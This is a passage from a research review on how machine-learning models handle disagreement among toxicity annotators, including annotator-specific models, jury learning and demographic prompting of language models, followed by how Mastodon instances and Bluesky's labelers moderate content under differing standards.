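The sum runs over every pair of a text *i* and an annotator *j* who labelled it. *y*ᵢⱼ is the label that annotator gave, *p*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) is the prediction for that annotator, and ℓ is a penalty such as cross-entropy. The shared part learns from all the annotators' labels, while each output layer learns from the labels of one annotator. For a new post, the model returns five predicted votes, so an operator can see the expected split, such as three to two, and who is on each side.

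This design needs many labels from each person. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that each annotator in typical crowdsourced datasets supplies only about 20 labels or fewer for training, and that the two datasets in their study would each need over 2,000 output layers. Xu and Jurgens describe an alternative that works better with thousands of annotators. It represents each annotator by a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and a single output layer uses the embedding together with the text. Annotators who label in similar ways get similar embeddings.

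Neither version can predict the judgement of someone who has not labelled anything, but a model with one output per group can, because it requires only that person's group. However, in the 2023 experiment on the ecological fallacy, layers for real groups predicted ratings no better than layers for shuffled groups.

### Traits and survey answers as input

Another design describes the annotator to the model in words. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built one from two language models and the ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected:

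1. They wrote each annotator's traits and survey answers as English sentences and placed these before the comment. The survey covered people's use of social media, their experience of toxic comments and whether they thought such comments were a problem.
2. The first model, RoBERTa, predicted that annotator's rating from 0 to 4. Training minimised the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.
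3. The second model, GPT-2, read only the comment and named the groups it targeted.
4. The program found the annotators who belonged to those groups and averaged their predicted ratings.

The table compares this system with one that saw only the text. Lower errors are better.

| Prediction | Text only | Text, traits and survey answers | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
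| How much a comment's ratings vary | 1.16 | 0.78 | 33% |
| The target group's average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |

The 33% gain is probably the easiest of the three to achieve, because a text-only model predicts the same rating for every reader of a comment and so predicts no disagreement. The third row is the most relevant to moderation, because a platform could use such predictions to find posts that most people accept but the targeted group does not, and send them to a human moderator. However, GPT-2 first has to identify the right group. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, its answer was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%.

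Traits alone reduced the error for individual ratings to 0.79, and survey answers alone did equally well. So did a combination of just race, social media use and whether the reader considers toxic posts a problem. A platform might therefore be able to avoid asking about sexual orientation or gender identity. The study doesn't reliably rank single traits, though. The models that used only gender, only LGBT status or only social media use all had the same error of 1.0, which is worse than using no information about the reader. This suggests they failed to train properly.

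Zhang and Çöltekin encode annotators' traits as numbers instead of sentences. Training moves the numbers for two annotators' profiles closer together when they give a text the same label and further apart when they disagree. On a hate speech dataset, this model had an F1 score of 0.725 for individual labels, compared with 0.608 for a model with one output per annotator and 0.415 for one that used only the text. It also did better than both on the toxicity ratings by Kumar and colleagues.

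Those comparison models were very weak. Annotators had marked about 43% of the hate speech test items as hateful and 45% of the toxicity items as toxic, so a program that gave every item the positive label would have F1 scores of about 0.60 and 0.62. It would beat the text-only model on both datasets, and on toxicity it would also beat the model with one output per annotator. The text-only model's weakness may be why the lead over it on hate speech almost disappeared when Zhang and Çöltekin switched to RoBERTa.

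An annotator's 50 nearest neighbours, the people with the closest profiles, shared that annotator's level of education more than 2.5 times as often as expected by chance, but shared their race only 1.2 to 1.4 times as often. These ratios don't show that education matters more than race. The profiles already contain both traits, so people with the same education start out with similar numbers. When most annotators belong to one race, neighbours will often share a race by chance, which limits how high the ratio for race can go.

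### Learning about groups or recognising people

Like Zhang and Çöltekin's model, Fleisig and colleagues' model may have used detailed profiles to recognise individuals. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of traits and survey answers belonged to more than one person, and about 18 of the 20 or so comments each annotator rated would have been in the training set.

When Fleisig and colleagues added an identification number for each profile, the error for individual ratings rose from 0.69 to 0.74. This seems to count against the idea that recognising people is useful, since an explicit number should then have helped. But they suspect that their model makes poor use of arbitrary numbers, because language models learn from words that have meanings.

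Testing a model on people it has never seen settles this. Orlikowski and colleagues ran such a test in *Beyond Demographics* and found that demographic traits barely improved predictions, which suggests that their models had mostly learned to recognise individuals.

### Modelling the annotator's group and the target group together

A model given only an annotator's broad demographic group cannot identify individual annotators. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) uses just four annotator groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White) and the same four as target groups. Its model also represents the relationship between the annotator's group and the target group. A Black annotator may judge a post about Black people differently from a post about Asian people, and a single setting for "Black annotator" would not capture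 that difference.

The model adds three sets of numbers, one for the text *x*, one for the annotator's group *a* and one for the target group *t*:

*z* = *h*(*x*) + *Wₐeₐ* + *Wₜeₜ*

The model makes its prediction by adding the outputs of two layers, one for the annotator's group and one for the target group. Both take *z* as input. Because the annotator's layer also receives the information about the target, the model can learn that a group reacts differently to posts about itself. It needs eight sets of group-specific parts, four for annotators and four for targets, instead of sixteen, one for each possible pair. Training on a Black annotator's rating of a post about Asian people changes only the parts for Black annotators, the parts for Asian targets and the shared parts.

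The table gives F1 scores on Measuring Hate Speech, averaged so that each group counts equally. People had marked the target of each post for one test, while software had to detect it for the other, as it would on a real platform.

| Model | Target marked by people | Target detected by software |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator group and target group together | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Annotator's group written into the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
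| One output per target group, annotators ignored | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The joint model also caught toxic posts more evenly across groups. By each group's own labels, the share it caught differed by 17 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups, compared with 23 and 29 points for the other two models. On the ratings by Kumar and colleagues, a version that learned one label per group had an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.60 and 0.56.

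These gains are larger than most studies of group traits report, but it isn't clear that group information produced them. The three models differ in structure as well as in the information they use, and the comparison has no version with shuffled groups. The tests also count only ratings by people from the same racial group as the target. They measure how well the model predicts Black annotators' ratings of posts about Black people, but not how well it predicts other annotators' ratings of those posts.

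Training the model on individual ratings instead of one combined label per group raised the F1 score only from 0.64 to 0.65, which is within the variation between training runs. The model cannot distinguish between two Black annotators, for example, so it can learn little from their disagreement.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, has the operator choose explicitly whose predicted ratings count. The model learns from individual ratings to predict how a particular annotator would rate a text, using the text and the annotator's traits and individual identity. The operator specifies the makeup of the jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws matching annotators from its pool, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It also shows the operator the spread of the predicted ratings.

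Suppose a site removes any post that at least seven of twelve jurors call toxic, and the jury considers the post mocking immigrants' speech. The model predicts that three quarters of immigrants and one quarter of other people would call it toxic.

| Immigrants on the jury | Other jurors | Expected votes for "toxic" | Verdict on the expected votes | Chance that a randomly drawn jury removes the post |
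|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | Stays up | 1% |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | Stays up | 16% |
| 8 | 4 | 7 | Removed | 64% |
| 12 | 0 | 9 | Removed | 95% |

Every row uses the same post and the same predictions, and only the jury seats change. The last column shows why a system should draw many juries instead of one. When eight of the twelve jurors are immigrants, more than a third of juries would leave the post up because of which immigrants and which four other people the system happened to pick.

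The verdict also depends on the predictions. If only half of immigrants would really object, a jury with eight of them would produce five votes on average to remove the post, so it should stay up. An operator who gives immigrants most of the seats is then acting on the model's wrong prediction of their views.

Gupta and colleagues use weights instead of seats. For each target group, the operator gives every annotator group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the example, giving immigrants two thirds of the weight would produce an average probability of 0.58, the same as seven votes out of twelve. The weights affect only the final step, so a site can change them without retraining the model. With either method, the operator must still decide which groups deserve the seats or the weight.

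### Tuning a filter to one user

A filter can also be tailored to a single user. The simplest way is to keep the same classifier and adjust that user's threshold. Kumar and colleagues tested this with Perspective scores and participants' answers about which comments they personally wanted to see. For each participant, they tried every threshold from 0 to 1 and kept the one with the highest F1 score. The median was 0.61.

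With the best single threshold for everyone, the filter agreed with participants 37% of the time. Personal thresholds raised this to 68% on average, which Kumar and colleagues describe as an 86% improvement in accuracy. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. Accuracy improved by 20.6% when people were grouped by age, 10.8% by the importance of religion to them and 7.5% by gender. Grouping by politics or LGBTQ+ status made no difference, and grouping by race slightly reduced accuracy.

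The 86% figure overstates the benefit of personal tuning. The shared threshold was chosen for the best F1 score, which led it to flag nearly every comment. Its accuracy and precision imply that participants wanted to avoid only about a third of the comments, so a filter that removed nothing would have been right about 66% of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds. Kumar and colleagues also don't describe testing the thresholds on new comments. A threshold chosen to fit 20 ratings will usually fit those ratings better than the next 20. For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was 0, which hides every comment.

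Moving a threshold also can't change the order in which a classifier ranks comments. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although nobody who rated it found it toxic. It gave 0.48 to an all-caps comment calling a party's politicians clowns, which participants considered fairly toxic. No threshold would hide the insult but show the compliment, because any threshold low enough to catch the insult also catches the compliment.

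A model that learns from the user's own ratings can do better, since it can pick up, for example, that the user tolerates swearing but dislikes political abuse. Zhang and Çöltekin cite Kanclerz and colleagues (2021), who found that even a few ratings of highly controversial texts were enough for a personalised model to clearly outperform a general one.

### Asking a language model to answer as someone else

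Training a model on individual ratings is expensive, and many datasets don't have them. Sociodemographic prompting avoids this training: the user asks an existing language model how a person with certain traits would rate a text and treats the answer as an estimate of how people with those traits would judge it.

Early results were poor. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) reports that Sun and colleagues (2025) found that language models agreed most with White annotators on politeness and offensiveness, and that adding demographic traits to the prompt rarely improved agreement. Kamruzzaman and colleagues then tested every combination of traits on five small open models, measuring agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

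The results were most encouraging for toxicity, where four of the five models agreed with people more when the prompt included one to three of the annotator's traits. Agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323 for a version of Mistral when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and politics, and from 0.157 to 0.294 for a version of Qwen when it gave their age, LGBTQ status and how much religion mattered to them. Adding more traits lowered agreement again, and the prompt with all eight was never the best. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no traits. Mentioning race cut one model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and another's from 0.244 to 0.101.

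Some of the gains on toxicity may be luck. Eight traits can be combined in 255 ways, and the best of 255 prompts will usually beat a single prompt without traits even if traits are useless. The one prompt with all eight traits never came first, which is unsurprising for the same reason. But luck doesn't explain why agreement peaked with so few traits, because there are more combinations of four traits than of three. A user also couldn't easily guess which traits to include, because the traits that most influenced people's own ratings were not reliably the ones that improved the models.

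An average over all annotators can also hide opposite effects on different groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on the POPQUORN comments and emails and a set of tweets, with and without a description of the annotator. It compared the probability a model assigned to each of five ratings with how often people in the annotator's group gave that rating. The measure is how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, for the two distributions to match.

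Describing the annotator made almost no difference on average for models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use. But on offensiveness, it moved the models' ratings further from those of Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. For Black annotators, the change was equivalent to moving about 30% of a model's probability one step further from their ratings on the scale. The descriptions did not help larger models more than smaller ones. They slightly improved the predictions of models without instruction training for every group.

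The next table shows how each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the overall average, and how much the group's description changed the instruction-trained models' ratings. Both columns are in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | Actual difference | Change caused by the description |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
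| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models respond to a stereotype of the group. The clearest case is women, because the models predicted that they would be stricter and they were not. The case of Black annotators is less certain, because Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the same ratings and showed that the racial differences in POPQUORN may be due to chance. Nobody therefore knows exactly how much the models' predictions should have changed for Black annotators.

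Describing an annotator's group to a model can move its ratings closer to or further from that group's without the model having understood or stereotyped the group. For offensiveness, the more a description raised a model's ratings, the further they moved from people's, whichever group it named. The models rated emails as less polite than people did, so almost any description that raised their politeness ratings brought them closer to people's. Describing an Asian annotator raised these ratings, although Asian annotators themselves gave below-average ratings.

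Telling a model to answer as a member of a group can also hide disagreement within that group. Four women in POPQUORN rated an angry comment about men who make laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". When the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was told to answer as a woman, it gave a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all".

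Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, examine the same ability for hate speech. A fair test should also include people, because they often have to guess what another group thinks as well. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), participants estimated what fraction of non-binary people would call a comment toxic, and language models answered the same question in the same format.

### Individuals and averages

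Traits may be more useful for predicting a group's average than one member's judgement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain why by dividing each judgement into three parts. The first is how people in general see the text, the second is how the annotator's traits shift this, and the third is everything else about that person. Traits can help with the second part but never with the third. When a model predicts the average of *n* people, the expected squared error is

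(error about the group's expected judgement)² + σ²/*n*

where σ² is the variance of the third part. Suppose traits reduce the model's error about the expected judgement from 0.20 to 0.15, and σ² is 0.20. For one person, the total falls from 0.24 to 0.2225, a reduction of 7%. For the average of 20 people, it falls from 0.05 to 0.0325, a reduction of 35%. The traits are equally informative in both cases, but individual variation hides their effect in the first.

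Wang and colleagues tested this on DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN. They gave some models only instructions and also trained others on the ratings. The table compares models that received only the text with models that also received the annotator's traits and reasoned about how these might matter. It reports balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy for individuals | Squared error for group averages | Squared error for all annotators' average |
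|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, text | 0.587 | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Instructions only, text and traits | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| Trained, text | 0.583 | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Trained, text and traits | 0.565 | 0.181 | 0.075 |

Telling the model people's traits either had no effect on its predictions for individuals or made them slightly worse, but it reduced the errors for averages. This is consistent with the human ratings, where no single trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

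But part of the improvement may have nothing to do with groups. The models answered yes or no for each annotator. If 40% of people find a post offensive and a model that sees only the text answers "no" for all of them, the squared error of its average is 0.16. A model that answers "yes" for a randomly chosen 40% has an average with no error, even though it has no information about who objects. Giving a model different profiles makes its answers vary, which could improve the average in the same way. This would explain why the biggest gains were for the average of all annotators, where group differences should matter least. Repeating the test with shuffled profiles would show how much of the gain depends on real traits.

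### Which inputs help, and by how much?

The most direct comparison of inputs uses the ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, because Fleisig and colleagues and the jury learning team both tested their models on them. The figures come from Fleisig and colleagues and are average errors in predicting one person's rating on a five-point scale.

| Model | Information about the annotator | Error |
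|---|---|---|
| Fleisig and colleagues | None | 0.88 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Traits | 0.79 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Traits and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Jury learning | Traits | 0.81 |
| Jury learning | Traits and identity | 0.61 |

Telling the jury model which annotator it was predicting reduced its error by a quarter, because it could then use what it had learned from that person's other ratings. In Fleisig and colleagues' model, traits and survey answers each reduced error by about 10%, and together they reduced it by 22%. These reductions are the most one should expect from such information, because the profiles were detailed enough to identify most annotators. The results in *Beyond Demographics* suggest that traits provide almost no benefit when the model has never seen the person.

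Demographic traits probably help a little in predicting a group's average judgment, but the size of the gain is uncertain until researchers compare real profiles with shuffled ones. In the one study that tested it, adding the target group to the annotator's group raised F1 by 0.10, though the cause of that gain is also uncertain. Describing a group in a prompt is the least dependable method, and for offensiveness it worsened the estimates for Black women most. A site that wants to fit its filter to a new user would probably learn more by asking that person to rate a few contested posts than by asking for their age, race and gender.

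## What happens to a single standard across independently run servers?

On Mastodon, each server sets and enforces its own rules, so no single standard for toxicity applies across the network. The written rules are still much alike. Servers differ more openly over which posts need a warning, and nobody has measured whether they apply their rules in the same way.

### How a post travels between instances

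Eugen Rochko founded Mastodon in 2016 as open-source software for running a social network similar to Twitter. Anyone can install it on a server, and users call each independently run server an instance. A person joins one instance and must obey its rules, but can follow people on other instances. Michigan Public (2022) quoted Rochko as saying that "nobody is in control of the entire network."

Instances exchange posts through a shared protocol called ActivityPub, an arrangement known as federation. Other software uses the same protocol, and the connected services make up the Fediverse.

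Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, give the example of Dave, who writes a sexually explicit post on instance Z, which permits pornography. Bob follows Dave from instance X, which forbids it.

1. When Bob chose to follow Dave, instance X subscribed to Dave's posts on Bob's behalf.
2. Dave publishes the post, and instance Z sends a copy to instance X.
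3. The copy appears in Bob's feed. It also appears in a shared feed of everything that X's users have subscribed to, where Alice sees it even though she doesn't follow Dave.
4. Alice reports the post to X's moderators.

The moderators can delete the copy on X or block Dave's account, but they can't remove the original from Z. If Z keeps sending such posts, they can act against the whole instance. Spencer-Smith and Tomaz (2025), in *Labour pains*, describe two ways to do so. Silencing Z still lets Bob follow Dave, but stops him from sharing Dave's posts with other people on X. Blocking Z, also called defederation, ends contact between the two instances.

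Moderators of the instance Todon.nl silenced another instance, Switter.at, because many of its images lacked a "sensitive" marker. In 2019, many large instances blocked Gab, which promoted far-right and white supremacist content. Gab's users could still post to one another, but people on the instances that blocked it no longer received their posts.

Blocking a whole server is a blunt response to a disagreement about one kind of post. If X blocks Z, Bob loses contact with everyone on Z, including people who have never posted anything explicit.

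### Toxicity on 30 instances

In 2022, Zia and colleagues published an early measurement of toxicity across instances of Pleroma, a platform similar to Mastodon. They used Perspective to score 9.9 million posts from the 30 largest instances and counted any post above 0.5 as toxic. Overall, 12% of the posts were toxic. The share was between 7% and 23% on most instances, less than 3% on three, and 80.7% on one.

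The instance with 80.7% was for adult content, and Perspective mainly flagged conversations about sex. Jigsaw defines toxicity as language likely to drive people away, which such conversations seem unlikely to do on an adult instance. The figure therefore reflects a mismatch between Perspective and this community more than how its members treated each other.

Of the 30 instances, 26 received more toxic posts from other instances than their own users wrote. Most toxic posts came from elsewhere because 86% of all posts did. In Zia and colleagues' totals for the 30 instances, 17.6% of local posts were toxic, compared with about 11% of imported ones. This suggests that imported posts were less toxic overall, although they infer that people tend to import posts that are more toxic than local ones. An instance with strict rules and diligent moderators would still receive many posts that other instances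 had allowed.

### A classifier for each instance

An instance could automate its own standard by training a classifier on its moderators' decisions. Zia and colleagues tested this in the 2022 study, and a partly different team tested it again in 2025. Neither team had moderators' decisions, so both trained on Perspective's scores instead.

Both studies report macro-F1. For one category, such as harmful posts,

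F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of harmful posts the model flags, *FP* is the number of harmless posts it flags, and *FN* is the number of harmful posts it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for harmless posts. Both categories count equally, even if harmful posts are rare.

The table shows three invented models on an instance with 1,000 posts, of which 75 are harmful.

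| Model | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | F1, harmful | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 75 | 0 of 925 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Cautious | 45 of 75 | 40 of 925 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Overeager | 60 of 75 | 565 of 925 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The 2022 models averaged 0.84, but each was trained on 80% of the posts on its instance, far more than a volunteer could label. With 500 labelled posts, the average was 0.52, and even with 10,000 it was only 0.75.

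To save labour, Zia and colleagues had instances share models. In their system, ModPair, each instance uses the models of the three others whose vocabulary is most like its own and takes a majority vote. This raised the average to 0.89. Choosing similar instances mattered because models did not always work well on other instances' posts. The adult instance's model scored 0.95 on posts from that instance but averaged 0.69 on posts from others.

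Perspective had labelled every post, so the instances that lent models and those that borrowed them were bound to agree about what was toxic. To imitate local norms, the researchers took each instance's favourite topic and relabelled all toxic posts about it as harmless. Training on these labels lowered the average score of the instances' own models by 4.7%, while reversing a random 25% of labels lowered it by 11.9%. A consistent local exception may be easier to learn than random changes, but it also changed fewer labels, because fewer than 25% of posts were toxic on most instances.

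### Differing norms or scarce data?

Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, gave each model a more realistic 128 labelled posts. They used 219,577 posts from 50 Mastodon instances. Their system, FedMod, uses federated learning. Each instance trains a model on its own posts, exchanges the model's internal numbers with other instances, averages the numbers it receives with its own, and continues training. The labelled posts never leave the instance.

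The table shows average macro-F1 for three tasks. In the last column, each instance worked with the two others whose trending hashtags were most similar.

| Task | Source of the labels | Instance alone | With two similar instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find harmful posts | Perspective | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Find posts by bots | Owners of the accounts | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Find posts with content warnings | Authors of the posts | 0.53 | 0.58 |

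Scores differed widely between instances, which the averages don't show. When instances worked alone, the model for harmful posts scored 0.76 on one instance and 0.36 on another. Flagging nothing would have scored about 0.45 or more on any of the 50 instances, so the second model did worse than that and must have flagged a great many harmless posts.

The number of harmful examples each model had could explain this gap. At the average rate of 7.5%, 128 labelled posts include about ten harmful ones, and on an instance with a lower rate there might be two or three. Instances also differed in language and subject matter, and bots wrote 46% of the posts on the one that scored 0.36. Different norms cannot explain the gap, because Perspective applied the same definition on both instances. The total number of labelled posts can't explain it either, since each model had 128.

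Another result also points to scarce data, since adding partners helped more when each instance had fewer labelled posts. Increasing the number of partners from two to ten improved scores by 19.6% when each instance had 16 labelled posts, but by 4.2% when each had 128.

The 2025 team also simulated differences in norms. Half of the instances counted a post as harmful only if Perspective scored it above 0.8, while the others kept the threshold at 0.5. The models' scores on the instances with the 0.8 threshold fell by 2.7%, which could be due to chance. This disagreement is mild because both groups still rank posts in the same order. In a more extreme test, half of the instances swapped the harmful and harmless labels, and sharing models worked worse than working alone. Real disagreements probably fall between these cases. For example, instances may agree about threats but disagree about sexual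 jokes or angry posts about racism.

Of the three tasks, only the content-warning task used labels based on people's own judgements of sensitivity, and its score of 0.53 is barely better than flagging nothing. Zia and colleagues suggest that people have different ideas of what is sensitive. Some users may also have added a warning because of an image, which a text-only model cannot process. People also put content warnings on posts that aren't toxic, such as news about war. This is partly why, in the 2022 study, the warnings matched Perspective's classifications no better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.01).

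### The dispute over content warnings

A content warning on Mastodon hides a post behind a short title, such as "US politics", until the reader clicks. According to the essay *CW*, Rochko added the feature so that people could discuss television shows without spoiling them. People then began using it for many other subjects. The Daily Dot found warnings on discussions of cars, jobs and travel, and on photographs with eye contact, which some autistic people find uncomfortable. Some communities asked members to hide every mention of politics or breaking news.

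Many newcomers did not know these customs. In the two months after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Mastodon grew from 300,000 monthly active users to 2.5 million. A representative of IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, told Spencer-Smith and Tomaz that Black newcomers on some instances had received warnings for posting about racism and Black Lives Matter without hiding the posts.

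Johnathan Flowers, a philosopher who studies race and technology, criticised such demands in an interview with Hendrix (2022), *The Whiteness of Mastodon*. Flowers thinks content warnings are valuable for hiding a graphic depiction of a Black person's death, but objects to treating a conversation about racism as if it were racism. On some instances, Flowers said, even a theoretical discussion or academic research on race would need a warning. In Flowers's view, the custom protects white users from discomfort, and users of colour had been fighting it long before 2022.

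Supporters of content warnings see them as a courtesy. The essay *CW* calls them "a consent system for posts", because readers can decide whether they feel able to face a difficult subject. Warnings may also help writers who worry about burdening others, for example by making it easier to write about an illness. Queer developers did much of the work on Mastodon's protocol, and designed its features to protect people who had faced harassment on other platforms. One defender of the custom complained of newcomers "loudly proclaiming that content warnings are censorship". The blog post *your mastodon experience may vary* (2022) quotes this complaint and objects that the defender credited trans and queer feminists with building the network but never mentioned people of colour.

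Both sides want to protect marginalised people, but they weigh the burden of a warning differently. A reader can open a hidden spoiler with one click, but a Black user who often writes about everyday experiences of racism might have to hide a large part of what they post. Whether people find that reasonable depends partly on whether they see such posts as upsetting material or ordinary conversation. These accounts come from interviews and essays, so they cannot show how many Black users objected to the custom or welcomed it. Confusion about its purpose may have made the disagreement worse. *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media* (2025) suggests that social media users may lack a shared understanding of when to use warnings.

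Some instances never enforced the custom for politics. Moderators at Ursal in Brazil, Mastodon.uy in Uruguay and Khiar, which serves Persian and English speakers, saw the custom as "depoliticisation" or as oversensitivity in richer countries. An administrator at Mastodon.uy called it "a thing of people from the North". Geography doesn't fully explain the difference, since Colorid.es, an instance for Portuguese-speaking LGBTQ people, followed Mastodon's customs closely. Its members' need for safety may have mattered more than their region, but Spencer-Smith and Tomaz studied only seven instances, too few to separate the two.

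Users who dislike an instance's rules can start their own, and critics of the custom were often told to do so. Flowers answers that this advice underestimates the work. Running an instance costs money, and the moderators of an instance for Black users would have to read racist abuse to keep it away from everyone else. Other instances could also block a Black instance, which would reproduce segregation online. Flowers received a lot of racist abuse within eight hours of criticising Mastodon, although the moderators of Flowers's own instance responded quickly.

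Automation could make the dispute harder to settle locally. In the 2025 study, Zia and colleagues argue for tools that apply content warnings consistently across instances. Such a tool would need a standard for whether a post about racism requires a warning. If it were trained on existing warnings, it would probably reproduce the habits of the people who use them most.

### Similar rules on paper

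Instances differ much less in their written rules. Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026), in *Federating Governance*, collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 Mastodon instances in August 2024, excluding the largest, mastodon.social. About a third of the rules were not in English and were machine-translated. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to sort all the rules into 19 topics, with 76% accuracy against human labels.

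Hate speech was the most common topic, with 18% of the labels, followed by harassment (12%) and illegal content (10%). Rules on content warnings made up 7%. The paper presents these figures as percentages of instances, but the percentages for all topics add up to 100, so they are probably shares of all labels. The same priorities appeared on instances of every size, and the mix of topics was similar on instances devoted to different subjects.

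An instance's size mainly affected how much its rules covered and how they were written. An instance with ten times as many users had on average 34% more rules and 53% more words, and its rules were harder to read. The number of other instances it exchanged posts with made little difference.

These results show that instances' rules address the same concerns, but not that the instances share a standard. A rule that requires a warning on all political posts and a rule that requires one only on pictures of injuries would both count as "content warnings". Two rules against hate speech would look the same even if one instance's moderators removed reclaimed slurs and the other's did not.

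Enforcement can also change while the written rules stay the same, and a dataset of rules would not show it. Muralidharan and colleagues recovered old versions of the rules for 60 instances, and only 11 had changed them between October 2022 and January 2023. During the same wave of newcomers, the largest Italian instance, Mastodon.uno, kept its rules but for two or three months stopped removing messages that broke them. Its administrator told Spencer-Smith and Tomaz that checking every message had become impossible.

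### Do instances mean the same thing by "no harassment"?

To find out, researchers could show the same posts to moderators from many instances that ban harassment, and ask each moderator whether a post breaks their own instance's rule and what they would do about it. The posts should include both ordinary and contested ones, shown with their surrounding conversations.

The results would need a comparison within instances, because two moderators of the same instance may also disagree. Suppose two moderators from the same instance agree on 85% of posts, while two from different instances agree on 70%. The 15-point gap would suggest that instances have distinct standards. If both figures were 75%, the disagreement would come from individual moderators, and an instance's standard would depend on who was on duty. For instances with a single moderator, the researchers could ask the same person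 to judge the posts again some weeks later to check their consistency.

Federation also offers a natural experiment, because copies of the same post arrive on many instances. Researchers could check which instances removed their copy, but they would also need to know which copies a moderator had reviewed. A copy that stays up may never have been reported, so its presence doesn't prove that moderators approved of it.

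The research on Mastodon and Pleroma described here includes neither kind of study. The 2022 team left differences between administrators' labels for future work, and had to rely on Perspective again in its later study.

### Volunteers and shared blocklists

Moderators who agree about a rule can still enforce it unevenly when they are short of time. Anaobi, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Will Admins Cope?*, followed 1,740 Pleroma instances for ten months from December 2020. Of the instances that published administrator information, 71.6% had only one administrator. When administrators restricted another instance, they did so an average of 82.3 days after first contact with it. This average could overstate how slowly they reacted if the other instances caused no trouble for most of that time.

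Some complaints also take much longer to judge than others. A moderator can dismiss spam with a couple of clicks, but Mastodon.world's administrator said reports about Israel and Gaza required reading the whole context. The instance also needed moderators from more cultures and regions to understand such arguments.

Many moderators save time by consulting lists of instances that others have blocked. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, examined 1,807 Mastodon instances with at least ten active users. Only 364 published their own blocklists, and 169 of these gave reasons. Of those 169, 70% listed spam as a reason, 50% harassment or trolling, 38% hate speech and 18% racism. These figures provide evidence about enforcement that written rules do not, but moderators who never list racism may not have encountered a racist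 instance.

Shared blocklists bring back a common standard. One list, CARIAD, included instances that at least 51% of its sources had blocked, and a tool called FediCheck could apply it automatically. This is again majority voting, but by instances instead of annotators. If an instance harasses only one small group, that group's own instances may be the only ones to block it, and they can be outvoted. CARIAD's maintainers acknowledged that the list favoured perspectives from richer countries and gave marginalised communities too little protection.

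The 12 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much to rely on such lists. One had no time to check instances individually and welcomed the automatic updates. Another did not want to use "someone else's moral judgment" to block an entire community. The decision matters a great deal because an instance's blocklist applies to all its users, whereas people on Bluesky can choose many of their own blocklists and labelers.

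A lower threshold for listing an instance can protect small groups better, but it also gives each contributor more influence. The Bad Space, which focuses on threats to marginalised people, listed an instance once two separate communities had flagged it. Critics accused it of bias against instances run by trans people. *It’s possible to talk about The Bad Space without being racist* points out that the Fediverse has no census of who runs its instances, so it is unclear how anyone could check whether trans-led instances are overrepresented on the list.

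## Can layered moderation let communities keep different standards?

On Bluesky, one company moderates posts for everyone by default, and any other group can add its own moderation on top. A community can therefore use labels to warn its members about posts that the company ignores. The community has much less power to reverse the company's judgements, and its labels reach only people who choose to receive them.

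### How the layers work

Bluesky is a social network similar to Twitter, with 41 million users at the end of 2025. It runs on the AT Protocol, which splits a social network into separate services. One stores a person's posts, another gathers everyone's new posts into a public stream, and an app displays them. Services called labelers moderate by attaching labels such as "rude" or "spam" to posts or accounts. Bluesky contrasts this with Mastodon, where the same server stores and moderates people's posts. A Bluesky user who dislikes an optional labeler can drop it without moving their account. In 2024, the company argued that no single company can get safety right for every culture (Belshaw, *Bluesky's approach to decentralised moderation*).

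Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* describes three systems that work together:

- **Takedowns** remove posts or accounts from the data that apps receive.
- **Labels** come from the company's own labeler, which is built into the Bluesky app, and from any others the user adds.
- **Mutes and blocks** are the user's own decisions about particular accounts.

For most labels, users can choose to hide the posts, put them behind a warning or ignore the label. Each label also has a default setting for users who don't choose. By default, the app hides "rude" posts but only puts a warning on "intolerant" ones, which discriminate against protected groups and can still be opened with one click.

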